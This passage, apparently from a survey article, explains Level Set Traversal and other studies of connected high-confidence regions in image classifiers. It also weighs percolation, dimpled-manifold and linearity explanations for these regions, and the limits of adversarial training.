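Suppose an image has two pixels, with gradient g = (3, 4) and Δ = (2, 1). Then g · Δ = 10 and g · g = 25, so the part of Δ along the gradient is 10/25 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from Δ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to g because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. A hundredth of this perpendicular part is (0.008, −0.006).

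For the correction, εg is (0.006, 0.008), and the limit cuts both entries to 0.002, so the complete step is (0.006, −0.008). To a first approximation, the loss falls by 3 × 0.002 + 4 × 0.002 = 0.014, so a confidence of 0.95 would rise to about 0.963. Moving a hundredth of the way straight to the target would raise the loss by 0.10 and reduce the confidence to about 0.86.

The second pixel has moved away from the target because a two-pixel image has only one line perpendicular to the gradient. In an image with 150,528 values, removing one direction from Δ usually leaves nearly all of it intact.

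The program also replaces each correction with a running average of recent ones, which smooths out rapid back-and-forth changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues think this smoothing is why the classifier is often confident along the straight line from the source image to the final image too.

In a test on 500 images with a standard ResNet-50, the outputs differed from their targets by a root-mean-square average of 24 grey levels without the correction. A correction with ε at a tenth of its usual value reduced this to about 2. The whole procedure takes about a second per image on one graphics card, four times as long as an ordinary 100-step attack.

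### From a goose to a Scottish terrier

In the main example, the source image is a goose and the target image is a Scottish terrier. *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, a set of slides by Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, reports that ResNet-50's confidence in "goose" is 0.997 for the source image and 0 for the target image. Along the path, the goose gradually gives way to the terrier. The last image on the path clearly shows a terrier, but the network still labels it a goose with very high confidence.

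They repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs of five images: the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. They also ran the pairs on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had learned from attacked images in which each pixel could change by up to 4 grey levels. Both networks stayed highly confident in the source class while the output images came to look almost exactly like the targets. On the adversarially trained network, faint traces of the source sometimes remained, such as parts of the terrier in the picture of the meerkat.

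A larger test used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, each with five random targets from other classes. It included standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table shows averages, with pixel differences converted to grey levels.

| Network | RMS difference from target | Largest pixel difference | Confidence at source | Confidence on line | Confidence in triangle |
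|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.0 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 190 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 2.8 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 209 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

All confidences are for the source class. The "line" runs straight from the source to an output, and the "triangle" has the source and two of its outputs as corners.

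For the standard networks, the outputs are very close to the target photographs. The adversarially trained networks required larger changes, and a few pixels changed almost completely. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used LPIPS, a distance computed from another network's hidden layers and meant to reflect how different two images look to people. It averaged 0.002 for the standard ResNet-50, 0.057 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 0.219 for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose outputs visibly retain parts of the source. The researchers judged likeness by eye and with such distances, without a panel of viewers.

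The line confidences are averages, so they could hide a short dip. If a line had eleven sampled points, ten with a confidence of 1 and one with 0.56, its average would be 0.96. The standard ResNet-50's average of 0.96 means that its confidence can be below one half at no more than 8 per cent of the sampled points, so it must predict the source class at at least 92 per cent of them. Balasubramanian and colleagues also plotted the median confidence along the lines for 1,000 pairs, and it stayed close to 1 throughout.

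### The path is almost a cross-fade

The results after different numbers of steps suggest that the traversal stays close to an ordinary blend of the two photographs. If the algorithm removed nothing along the gradient and made no correction, each step would cut the difference from the target by exactly 1 per cent. The second column below shows how much of the difference would then remain, and the other columns show what Balasubramanian and colleagues measured for 500 images on the standard ResNet-50.

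| Steps | Difference left in a pure blend | Measured RMS difference, grey levels | Confidence on line | Confidence in triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 36 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 13 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 4.8 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 2.0 | 0.960 | 0.56 |

The first three measurements fit a pure blend of photographs that start about 98 grey levels apart. After 400 steps, such a blend would still be 1.8 grey levels from the target, which is most of the measured distance of 2.0. The output is therefore roughly the target photograph with a very faint remnant of the source and a small perturbation.

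Another run, with steps five times as long, gives an estimate of the perturbation's size. Practically nothing of the source should remain after 400 of these steps, but the outputs still differed from their targets by about 1 grey level on average. Confidence in the source class averaged 0.985 along the straight lines to these outputs. So a perturbation of about 1 grey level was usually enough to keep the standard ResNet-50 confident in the source class all the way to a photograph of something else.

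This makes the clear straight line less surprising, because the path the algorithm follows is nearly straight. It also agrees with the repaired cross-fades on CaffeNet, which differed from the straight line by less than a grey level. But those paths joined two inputs that already had the same label, whereas Level Set Traversal constructs one of its endpoints.

On CIFAR-10, Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 sources and nine fixed targets, with 300 steps. For a standard wide residual network, the outputs were about 5 grey levels from their targets, and confidence on the lines averaged 0.985. For three adversarially trained networks, the outputs were 28 to 32 grey levels from their targets, and average confidence on the lines was 0.77 to 0.88. This was higher than the average confidence in the sources, 0.63 to 0.75, because the corrections can raise confidence.

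### A star-shaped part of the region

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the lines from one source to its outputs as the arms of a star-like structure within the superlevel set of the source class. They suggest that this structure may have as many arms as there are images in all other classes. That number is an extrapolation, because they tested five arms per source on ImageNet, but it is more plausible because they chose the targets at random.

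The result is informative because the straight lines are so long. They run from an image of a goose to within a few grey levels of images of a terrier, a meerkat, a gown and a cleaver. Finding a star-shaped part inside a region is not remarkable in itself, because any collection of straight lines from a common point is star-shaped, and so is even a small disc around an input.

For the photograph of the goose to be the centre of the whole superlevel set, confidence would also have to stay high along the straight lines from it to other photographs of geese and to adversarial images from other methods. In ResNet-50, confidence drops along the lines from many real images to ordinary adversarial images, so these real images are not centres at a high confidence level. No experiment so far has ruled out that some other input is a centre.

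To test what lies between the arms, Balasubramanian and colleagues took each source and formed all ten triangles whose corners are the source and two of its five outputs. They measured the confidence at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. The algorithm keeps the confidence at the corners within 0.2 of the source's, so for a source at 0.99, all three corners have at least 0.79. If the superlevel set for 0.79 (all images with at least that confidence) were convex, every point in the triangle would also have at least 0.79. The standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.56, so its superlevel sets are not convex.

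The average also overstates confidence in the space between the two lines from the source, because it includes points on the lines themselves. A triangular grid of 66 points has eleven points along each side, so 21 of them lie on those two lines. If these 21 have the average confidence for lines, the other 45 average only about 0.37 for the standard ResNet-50 and about 0.78 for the adversarially trained one.

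The standard network's confidence also falls abruptly. About 51 per cent of the triangle is within 0.1 of the source's confidence, and allowing a drop of 0.3 raises this share only to 54 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent must have an average confidence of roughly 0.2 or less. Low confidence is unsurprising near the side opposite the source, where the inputs blend, for example, a terrier and a meerkat, each with a weakened perturbation.

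In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 79 per cent of the triangle is within 0.1 of the source's confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to large changes. Part of the difference could come from how far the traversal's outputs were from the target, since the standard network's triangles were also more confident when the traversal stopped further away. But distance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard network's confidence averaged 0.61 at 4.8 grey levels from the target and 0.70 at 13, while the adversarially trained network's averaged 0.83 at 7.4. The two versions of DeiT-S don't show the same gap, as both average about 0.8 of the source's confidence over the triangle.

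A different measurement suggests that the high-confidence sets of robust networks are smaller than those of standard networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) changed random noise by gradient steps until a network's confidence in a class reached 0.9. They then calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in, giving more weight to directions with more variation. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the images varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible directions, whereas photographs of one class varied in about 20. On CIFAR-10, the count was about 3,060 of 3,072 for a standard network and only about 250 for the most robust networks.

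The two results need not conflict. Robust networks on CIFAR-10 typically have a confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7 even on test images that they label correctly, so many real images are outside the sets that Salvatore and colleagues examined. The triangle measurements compare each point with the source's confidence, which is a much easier standard. The starting points also matter, because if a set comes close to every random image, gradient steps barely move the noise, and the resulting images vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. A robust network could have a high-confidence set that is far from most noise but still fills most of the triangle between a photograph and two outputs.

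### Changes that a network ignores

Level Set Traversal grew out of research on excessive invariance, the failure of a network to respond to changes that alter what an image shows. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied it with networks that can run backwards, so that each set of final values corresponds to exactly one input. They could keep the values that determine the class, change the others, and compute the image that produces the new set. This allowed them to change the class content of almost any image in MNIST and ImageNet. Level Set Traversal needs only gradients, so it also works on ordinary networks, which cannot run backwards.

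In the follow-up *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training a network to ignore small perturbations can make it ignore meaningful changes too. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with human judges. To alter a digit, their program found a similar training image of another class, shifted or rotated it slightly to fit, and copied part of the difference. When it changed a limited number of pixels, at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images. On images whose human label had changed, an undefended network agreed with the judges 80 per cent of the time, while five defended networks agreed 27 to 58 per cent of the time.

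One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test images, its label would not change as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 of the full range. They altered 100 digits automatically within this limit. The network gave 96 of them their original label, but it agreed with the human judges on only 63. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with the judges on only 12 per cent. The guarantee was correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

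Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the changes because, without a limit, any misclassified image of another class would count as an example of excessive invariance. If a network labels a photograph of a terrier "goose", one could describe the photograph as a goose that has changed a great deal without changing its label. The output of Level Set Traversal is also very far from its source. We learn nothing from its label alone that we couldn't learn from a targeted attack on the terrier, but we do learn that a path connects it to the goose along which the network's confidence stays high.

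Later studies use other methods to find image changes that a network ignores. Level Set Traversal holds only the confidence in a single class constant. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) describes a stricter method that moves only in directions that leave the network's entire output unchanged to first order. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) studies metamers, different images that produce nearly the same values in a chosen hidden layer.

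*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that differ as much as possible while still strongly activating one unit of a network. The study tested 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50 and asked 25 people whether they could recognise such images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) similarly reverses the usual attack by requiring a large perturbation that leaves the label unchanged. Both studies support the general finding that networks are insensitive to some large changes, but the evidence for long, straight arms of high confidence seems to come mainly from the 2023 experiments.

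### Two perturbations of the same photograph

Let S be the photograph of the goose, T the photograph of the terrier and T + r the output of Level Set Traversal. The change r is small and people still see a terrier, but the network predicts "goose", so T + r is an adversarial version of T, like the result of an attack designed to make the network label the terrier "goose". The network also stays confident in "goose" along the whole straight line from S to T + r. An ordinary attack chooses r only for the end of that line. Level Set Traversal starts at S, where the network is already confident, and adjusts the perturbation as the blend moves towards the terrier. Because its path stays so close to the cross-fade, the final perturbation develops from ones that worked on earlier blends.

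Balasubramanian and colleagues compared two kinds of line between photographs of different objects, and confidence typically fell only along the lines to ordinary adversarial images. The high barriers in GoogLeNet might have come from either the different objects or the perturbation. At least on ResNet-50, a line between different objects can avoid a barrier, and whether it does depends on how the perturbation was found.

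The comparison between the traversal and the ordinary attack does not hold perturbation size constant. On the standard ResNet-50, the largest pixel change in a traversal output averages 12 grey levels, while the limit for the ordinary attack is unknown. The traversal output also still contains about 2 per cent of the source. A fairer test would allow both methods the same pixel changes and number of steps, then compare the lowest confidence along each line.

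A detector that relies on loss barriers may miss these outputs, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. The attacker might have to start the traversal from the detector's reference image, because a line without a loss barrier to one goose image does not guarantee such a line to another.

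## Why do these paths exist?

There is no accepted explanation for these paths, and the four main candidates explain different properties. High-dimensional geometry makes it plausible that the paths exist. Training may also create paths to hard images. The dimpled manifold model could explain why some paths run close to natural images, and the nearly linear behaviour of networks could explain why many are almost straight. The width theorem helps little here because it does not apply to large image classifiers.

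Researchers had not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, a simpler question than why these paths exist, when *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed the main hypotheses. Two of them, that networks are too linear and that adversarial examples lie off the surface formed by natural data, have also been proposed to explain the paths.

### Paths by chance in many dimensions

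Percolation theory began as a model of porous materials. In one version, each square of an infinite grid is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Two filled squares are connected if a chain of filled squares joins them, each sharing a side with the next. When p is small, the filled squares form separate, finite clusters. Above a critical value, about 0.59 for this grid, one infinite cluster appears. If each square were instead assigned at random to one of ten equally likely classes, each class would have about a tenth of the squares, too few to form an infinite cluster.

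In d dimensions, the squares become cubes with 2d neighbours each. A chain that enters a filled cube can continue through any of the other 2d − 1 neighbours, of which (2d − 1)p are filled on average. Chains die out if this number is below one and can branch without end if it is above one, so the threshold for p is roughly 1/(2d). For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 0.00016. If each class fills a tenth of the cubes, its share is about 600 times the threshold, so all ten classes can extend through the whole space at once. With 150,528 values and a thousand equal classes, as on ImageNet, each cube still has about 300 neighbours of its own class.

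The same reasoning gives the share P of filled cubes that belong to the infinite cluster. A cube is outside it only if none of its neighbours leads there. If we ignore chains that loop back, which matter little in many dimensions, then

1 − P = (1 − pP)²ᵈ ≈ exp(−qP), with q = 2dp

A positive solution exists only if q is above 1. The cluster contains about 80 per cent of the filled cubes at q = 2 and about 99.3 per cent at q = 5. For a class that fills a tenth of the cubes in 3,072 dimensions, q is about 614, and the share of its cubes outside the cluster is roughly e⁻⁶¹⁴. Vrabel and colleagues use d neighbours instead of 2d, which does not affect the conclusion.

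They apply this idea to networks with random weights. In the simplest case, the network has one output between 0 and 1. They conjecture that if two inputs, chosen independently of the weights, have nearly the same output, there is almost always a path between them on which the output stays within a small tolerance δ. The probability of an exception should shrink exponentially as the input dimension grows. Their proof sketch has four steps:

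1. The network's output can change only at a limited rate, so one can divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes inside any of them.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into overlapping intervals of width δ, and label each cube with an interval that contains all its outputs.
3. A chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label contains a continuous path on which the output stays in that interval.
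4. If the labels are independent and each has a probability of about δ, percolation theory implies that such a chain almost certainly exists.

Vrabel and colleagues call the result a conjecture because the independence in the fourth step is unrealistic. Independence also conflicts with the first step. If the output barely changes within a cube, it barely changes between neighbouring cubes either, so their labels must be nearly the same. If the labels were independent, the output could jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between neighbours.

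They expect these correlations to help, since a cube is then more likely to have neighbours with its own label. But correlation can also remove the advantage of having many dimensions. The earlier network responded only to x₁, and blue occupied two half-planes with red between them. If we add 3,000 more inputs with zero weight, nearly all neighbouring cubes have the same label, yet the two blue regions remain separate. Random weights are very unlikely to produce exactly this network, but it shows that positive correlation between neighbours is not enough for a proof.

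The sketch also requires each interval to have a reasonable share of the outputs, but untrained classifiers can assign labels extremely unevenly. Swaminathan and Akgün found that two ImageNet networks with random weights gave a single label to 97.7 and 98.1 per cent of images. Their untrained CIFAR-100 network gave all 10,000 test images the same label. This implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the other 99 labels together have a share below 0.0003 among such images, so at most one of those 99 could be above the percolation threshold. Their shares among all possible inputs may be different.

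Vrabel and colleagues tested connectivity on an untrained ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 inputs. An untrained network does not recognise natural photographs, so the researchers started from faint random noise and adjusted it until the loss for a chosen class fell below 0.0005. The straight line between two such inputs had a barrier, but two rounds of corrections produced a path of four segments with a confidence of at least 99.9 per cent throughout. The same search for inputs failed on GoogLeNet, probably because its input has many more dimensions.

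The experiment shows that a confident path does not require training. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, which concerns inputs chosen without regard to the weights, because the optimisation used the weights to choose these inputs. Both inputs also began as faint noise around the same blank image, so they may have been unusually easy to connect. Percolation does not explain why the path had only three bends, or why the repaired paths on CaffeNet were almost straight, because a chain of cubes can take any route.

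### Passages to hard training images

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that training creates the connections. It starts from the finding of Fawzi and colleagues that decision regions are connected. Some training images are hard to classify and lie apart from the rest of their class. To include them in a connected region, the network may have to bend its boundaries and create "bridges" through areas where it has little information. Adversarial examples would then lie on these bridges.

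If the hypothesis is right, a network trained without the hard images should need fewer bridges and be harder to attack. To find these images, Li and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, each for 25 passes through the data, and selected the training images that all ten always misclassified. They then trained a deeper network on each of three datasets: the full training set, the set without the hard images, and the full set minus an equal number of randomly chosen images.

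The network trained without the hard images classified more adversarial test images correctly than the other two, and slightly fewer ordinary ones. The size of the training set can't be the cause, because removing random images didn't produce the same gain. Li and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves and trained one network per dataset, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to chance.

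Several other causes could produce the same gain in robustness. Images that ten networks misclassify may have wrong labels, show unusual objects or resemble another class. Removing them makes the task easier and may leave more room between the classes, whether or not any paths disappear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since a rigorous test would have to locate the paths. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that a gain from removing a supposed cause is not enough evidence, and that making the cause worse should also reduce robustness. One could test this hypothesis by adding hard images in stages and measuring both the robustness and the paths that lead to those images.

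It is also unclear why training would create a passage. Training reduces the loss on the training images, and a separate pocket around a hard image would reduce it just as well. A narrow network may be unable to form pockets, but that would not explain passages in wide networks. If regions are already connected before training, as Vrabel and colleagues conjecture, training may not need to create the passages.

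Li and colleagues also let a network represent each class by several clusters, so that it could keep distant groups apart, but it assigned almost all images of a class to the same cluster. This suggests that training does not readily separate groups within a class even when the design allows it, although clusters in a hidden layer are not the same as pieces of a decision region.

Adversarial examples also seem too common and too consistent to lie only on a few accidental paths. Kurakin and colleagues could make them from almost any ImageNet photograph. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, points out that an adversarial example made for one network often fools other networks too, and they may even assign it the same wrong class. If the paths were arbitrary products of a single training run, different networks should agree less often.

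### A boundary that follows the natural images

Natural images occupy only a small part of the input space. Researchers often assume that they lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that a network's decision boundary ends up almost parallel to this manifold.

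"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. First, the decision boundary moves close to the whole sheet on which natural images lie, which the paper calls clinging. Then the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If cats belong above the boundary and guacamole below it, the boundary dips slightly under the cats and rises slightly over the guacamole. A small step perpendicular to the sheet is then enough to make the classifier label a cat as guacamole, even though the nearest real picture of guacamole is far away.

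The model also implies a linking path, although Shamir and colleagues do not discuss one. Take the blue, red and blue strip again, but let z be the distance above the sheet of data. Suppose that blue's lead over red is

5s − 50z

where s is 1 over the blue parts of the sheet and −1 over the red part. (A real network would change s gradually.) The boundary lies 0.1 above the sheet over blue and 0.1 below it over red. On the sheet, every image has the correct label with a confidence of 0.993.

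A path can start from a blue image at −1.5, move down by 0.2, run parallel to the sheet to 1.5 and move back up. Blue's lead rises from 5 to 15 on the way down, is 5 under the red images, and returns to 15 under the other blue part. The network's confidence in blue never falls below 0.993. Under the red part, every point on the path is a slightly altered red image that the network labels blue. If the boundary follows the sheet everywhere, such a path can join any two groups while staying near natural images.

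The same example shows why an ordinary adversarial example can make a poor waypoint. Moving the red image at 0 down by 0.2 changes its label to blue with a confidence of 0.993. But on the straight line from the blue image at −1.5 to this altered image, only a third of the perturbation is present at −1, where the red part begins. The confidence in blue drops to 0.16 there, and the label is red from −1 to −0.75. The classifier is confident in blue at both ends, but the line leaves the class, as often seems to happen on ImageNet. If the waypoint is 0.6 below the red image instead of 0.2, the confidence in blue stays at 0.993 or more on the whole line.

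For real images, this implies a path through realistic intermediate pictures, each with a small perturbation. It does not directly apply to cross-fades, because a double exposure of two photographs is not a natural image. The middle of a cross-fade can therefore lie far from the sheet, where Shamir and colleagues expect boundaries to differ between networks.

### How well does the dimpled model fit?

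Shamir and colleagues observed the two phases directly in small examples, where they trained networks with 4,000 hidden units on points that lay on a line in the plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data in the first few passes and then bent around the individual points. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50 also fell quickly and then fluctuated, though it was already small before training.

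*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) likewise shows that small input changes can greatly alter the output of a network with random weights, so a nearby boundary alone is not evidence of a clinging phase.

To measure the direction of adversarial perturbations, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer values and reconstructs it. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its part within the sheet. For a random step in n dimensions and a sheet of k dimensions, this ratio is about √(n/k), so even random steps are mostly perpendicular to the sheet. They also restricted some attacks to the sheet and others to directions perpendicular to it. The last two columns compare the lengths of these attacks with that of an unrestricted attack.

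| Dataset | Sheet dimensions | Ratio, random step | Ratio, attack | Attack within sheet | Perpendicular attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

The attacks were more perpendicular than random steps only on CIFAR-10, and were less perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier works well on it, but this would not explain the ImageNet result.

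A network without a dimpled boundary could also produce the lengths in the last two columns. Suppose the network is linear over the short distance of an attack, and let g be its gradient. The shortest step to the boundary has a length proportional to 1/|g|. If the step must stay within the sheet, only the part of g in the sheet counts, which lengthens the step by exactly the ratio in the fourth column. Those ratios are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured increases of 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. The results therefore fit any locally linear network whose gradient is spread over many directions, including those outside the sheet.

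The approximate sheet is also too coarse to show what happens just beside it. For ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of about 39 between a photograph and its reconstruction, while the shortest adversarial step was about 0.15. Their reported mean squared error implies a smaller distance of about 4, but this is still 26 times as long as the step.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) avoids this problem by studying data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Its networks have one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and training changes only that layer's weights. Each update to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.

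Suppose that ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the data and that k units are active at a given input. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

This is about 0.47 when half the units are active and 90 per cent of the dimensions are perpendicular, however many training examples there are. The paper also proves that a perpendicular step changes the label, and that the direction of the step is the same for every input with the same original label.

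A linking path needs a shared direction. If the labels are plus and minus, a step along this direction towards minus does not increase the output of any unit that favours plus, and it increases the output of every active unit that favours minus. For two minus inputs in the subspace, shifting the whole straight line between them far enough in this direction makes every point on it minus. Two short segments connect the inputs to the shifted line and complete a minus path between them, like the parallel path in the dimpled example but for a trained network. This argument follows from their proof and works as long as at least one minus unit is active at every point of the original line.

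However, the theorem covers only very small networks at realistic input sizes. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. Real images also do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variation, but training can still change the weights in the other directions because they contain the remaining 5 per cent.

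Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust to perpendicular steps. As with the small weight ε in the worked example, this should move a connecting path further out, but it doesn't necessarily break the connection.

The best-known rival explanation is that images contain real but fragile patterns that a network can use and people do not notice. The main evidence is that a network trained only on adversarial images, with the wrong labels the attack aimed for, can still classify many ordinary images correctly. Shamir and colleagues reply that the attack shifts the sheet of images up or down, and that training on the shifted sheet with the new labels gives almost the original boundary. They consider the two explanations complementary. They do not explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks, but hope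 the shared shape of the image sheet will help explain it.

### Why would the paths be nearly straight?

If the logits were exactly linear functions of the image, as they are of the last hidden layer, no straight line between two images with the same label would leave their region. A network that is only roughly linear can have the same property for many pairs. Let p and q be the leads of a class over its strongest rival at the ends of a line, and let K be the largest second derivative, in absolute value, of its lead over any rival as t runs from 0 to 1. Then the lead along the line is at least

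(1 − t)p + tq − K · t(1 − t)/2

The last term is largest at the midpoint, where it equals K/8. If K is less than eight times the smaller lead, the label cannot change. For a given curvature of the network, K grows with the square of the distance between the images, so distant pairs are more likely to have a barrier.

Linearity over short distances also explains why a small correction can remove a barrier. Suppose that increasing a pixel value by one grey level raises or lowers the lead by 0.0001 on average. Changing all 150,528 values by half a grey level, each in the favourable direction, then raises the lead by about 7.5. A cross-fade is therefore easy to repair for the same reason that a photograph is easy to attack. The repaired paths on CaffeNet fit this explanation, since their detours are tiny.

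Vrabel and colleagues offer three reasons, which they call speculative, why training might produce straight paths. First, training tends to find functions that don't vary sharply between similar inputs. They cite a result showing that the second derivative of a trained network with respect to its input is bounded, with a tighter bound for larger learning rates. A smaller second derivative means a smaller K.

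The second reason comes from the theory of extremely wide networks. Their predictions behave like weighted averages of the training labels, where training images more similar to the input get more weight. A blend of two geese may be more similar to geese than to anything else, so it would keep the label. This could also explain why the faint revolver blended with a golf ball raises the barrier, since training images of revolvers would shift the prediction away from "golf ball". Vrabel and colleagues do not test this explanation, and real networks are not infinitely wide.

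The third idea splits the output for a blend into the outputs for the two faded images plus a remainder. If the outputs for both faded images still favour the class and the remainder is small, the output for the blend will favour it too. One could measure the remainder directly on the thousands of image pairs whose barriers are already recorded.

Li and colleagues tested the related hypothesis that linearity causes adversarial errors. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and varied the penalty on large weights. The accuracy curves under attack crossed repeatedly, so no setting was consistently more robust. The confidence curves were clearly separate, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong labels. But a penalty on weights mainly reduces how steeply the output changes. A function with half the slope is just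 as linear, so the experiment does not isolate linearity.

Networks cannot be linear over the whole distance between two photographs, because the lines to ordinary adversarial images have high barriers.

### Do the paths become simpler during training?

If training favours simple functions, straight paths should become more common as it progresses. Vrabel and colleagues followed a ResNet18 over its first 30 batches and first 30 passes through CIFAR-10. At each stage, they made five pairs of synthetic inputs for each of the ten classes and measured the loss on the straight lines between them. The average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off, while the differences between pairs grew. The researchers think several competing effects may be involved. Because the inputs are synthetic and differ from stage to stage, the result may not carry over to photographs.

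The more recent data from Swaminathan and Akgün also count against steady simplification. In two training runs, they tried to fill one loop per class with a surface after 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes through CIFAR-100. After the first pass, the initial patch was enough for 16 per cent of the loops in one run and 13 per cent in the other. After 30 passes, it was enough for only 4 per cent in both, although test accuracy had risen from about 25 to 68 per cent. The median number of patches showed no consistent trend.

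These figures cover only about a hundred loops per stage. The test is also stricter than one for straight lines, because a patch that blends four images can leave the region even if the lines between pairs of them stay inside it. Still, loops were much easier to fill in trained networks than in the adjusted untrained ones, so any simplification may happen mostly at the start of training. That timing would fit both the early fall in barriers and the clinging phase.

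A study could help distinguish between these explanations by repairing cross-fades between the same photographs at every stage of training. Percolation predicts that paths exist from the beginning, whereas a general preference for simple functions predicts that the corrections get smaller as training proceeds. If passages to hard images matter, paths to those images should appear when the network first learns to classify them. The dimpled model predicts that the boundary changes close to the data. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes comparing the amount of boundary in the whole input space, near the training data, and near the border between training classes, which could be used to measure this change.

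## Would a wider or more robust network remove the paths?

Nguyen and colleagues advise giving a network at least one layer, preferably the first hidden layer, with more units than the input has values. Such a network can keep separate groups apart, but it may still join them, and keeping them apart does not necessarily make the network harder to attack.

### Freedom to separate regions

In the two-dimensional experiment, training could separate the blue groups once the network had three hidden units, which made the hidden layer wider than the input. CaffeNet's first layer is also wider than its input, yet Fawzi and colleagues found a path between every pair of inputs they tested.

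The training data probably account for the difference. In the plane, a modest number of red points can fill the gap between two blue groups, so a network that joins the groups through the gap misclassifies some of the red points. For images of 784 pixels, the barrier between two groups has 783 dimensions. A grid with only two points along each dimension would contain 2⁷⁸³ images, a number with 236 digits. Where the gap contains no training images, a network that joins the groups can have the same training loss as one that separates them.

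### Links and margins

How easy an image is to attack depends on its margin, the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. A link reduces an image's margin only if it passes closer to the image than the rest of the wrong region does. Separate regions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for large margins, as two small networks for the blue, red and blue strip illustrate.

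In the worked example with a weight of 0.01 on x₂, the blue region is connected, but the link crosses above the red block only at a height of more than 45. The red data at the edge of their block, where x₁ = 1, are about 0.1 away from the nearest blue input, which lies to their right and is not on the link. Changing the red logit of the network that ignores x₂ from −0.11 to −0.1991 makes blue win where 0.9|x₁| − 1.1 > −0.1991, or |x₁| > 1.001. This network also classifies all the data correctly, and its blue region consists of two separate half-planes. But a red input at x₁ = 1 turns blue if it moves by slightly more than 0.001, about a hundredth of the margin there in the network with the connected region.

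### What adversarial training guarantees

Most work on defences tries to enlarge margins, not to break links. The leading method is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the training images while the network learns from them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, give a general form that minimises the average, over the training images x, of

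J(x) + λ · (max J(x̂) − J(x))

J is the loss for the correct class, and the maximum is over every input x̂ in which no value differs from the corresponding value in x by more than ε. Usually ε is 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. λ sets how strongly training penalises a rise in the loss near x. With λ = 1, only the worst-case loss remains.

If the worst-case loss for an image is below log(2), the network gives the same label to every input in the box around that image. Successful adversarial training guarantees only this, and only if the program has found the true maximum loss. Programs search with a few gradient steps, commonly ten on CIFAR-10, and can miss an input with a higher loss. Training also guarantees nothing about new images, so researchers attack test images and report the robust accuracy, the share that the network still labels correctly.

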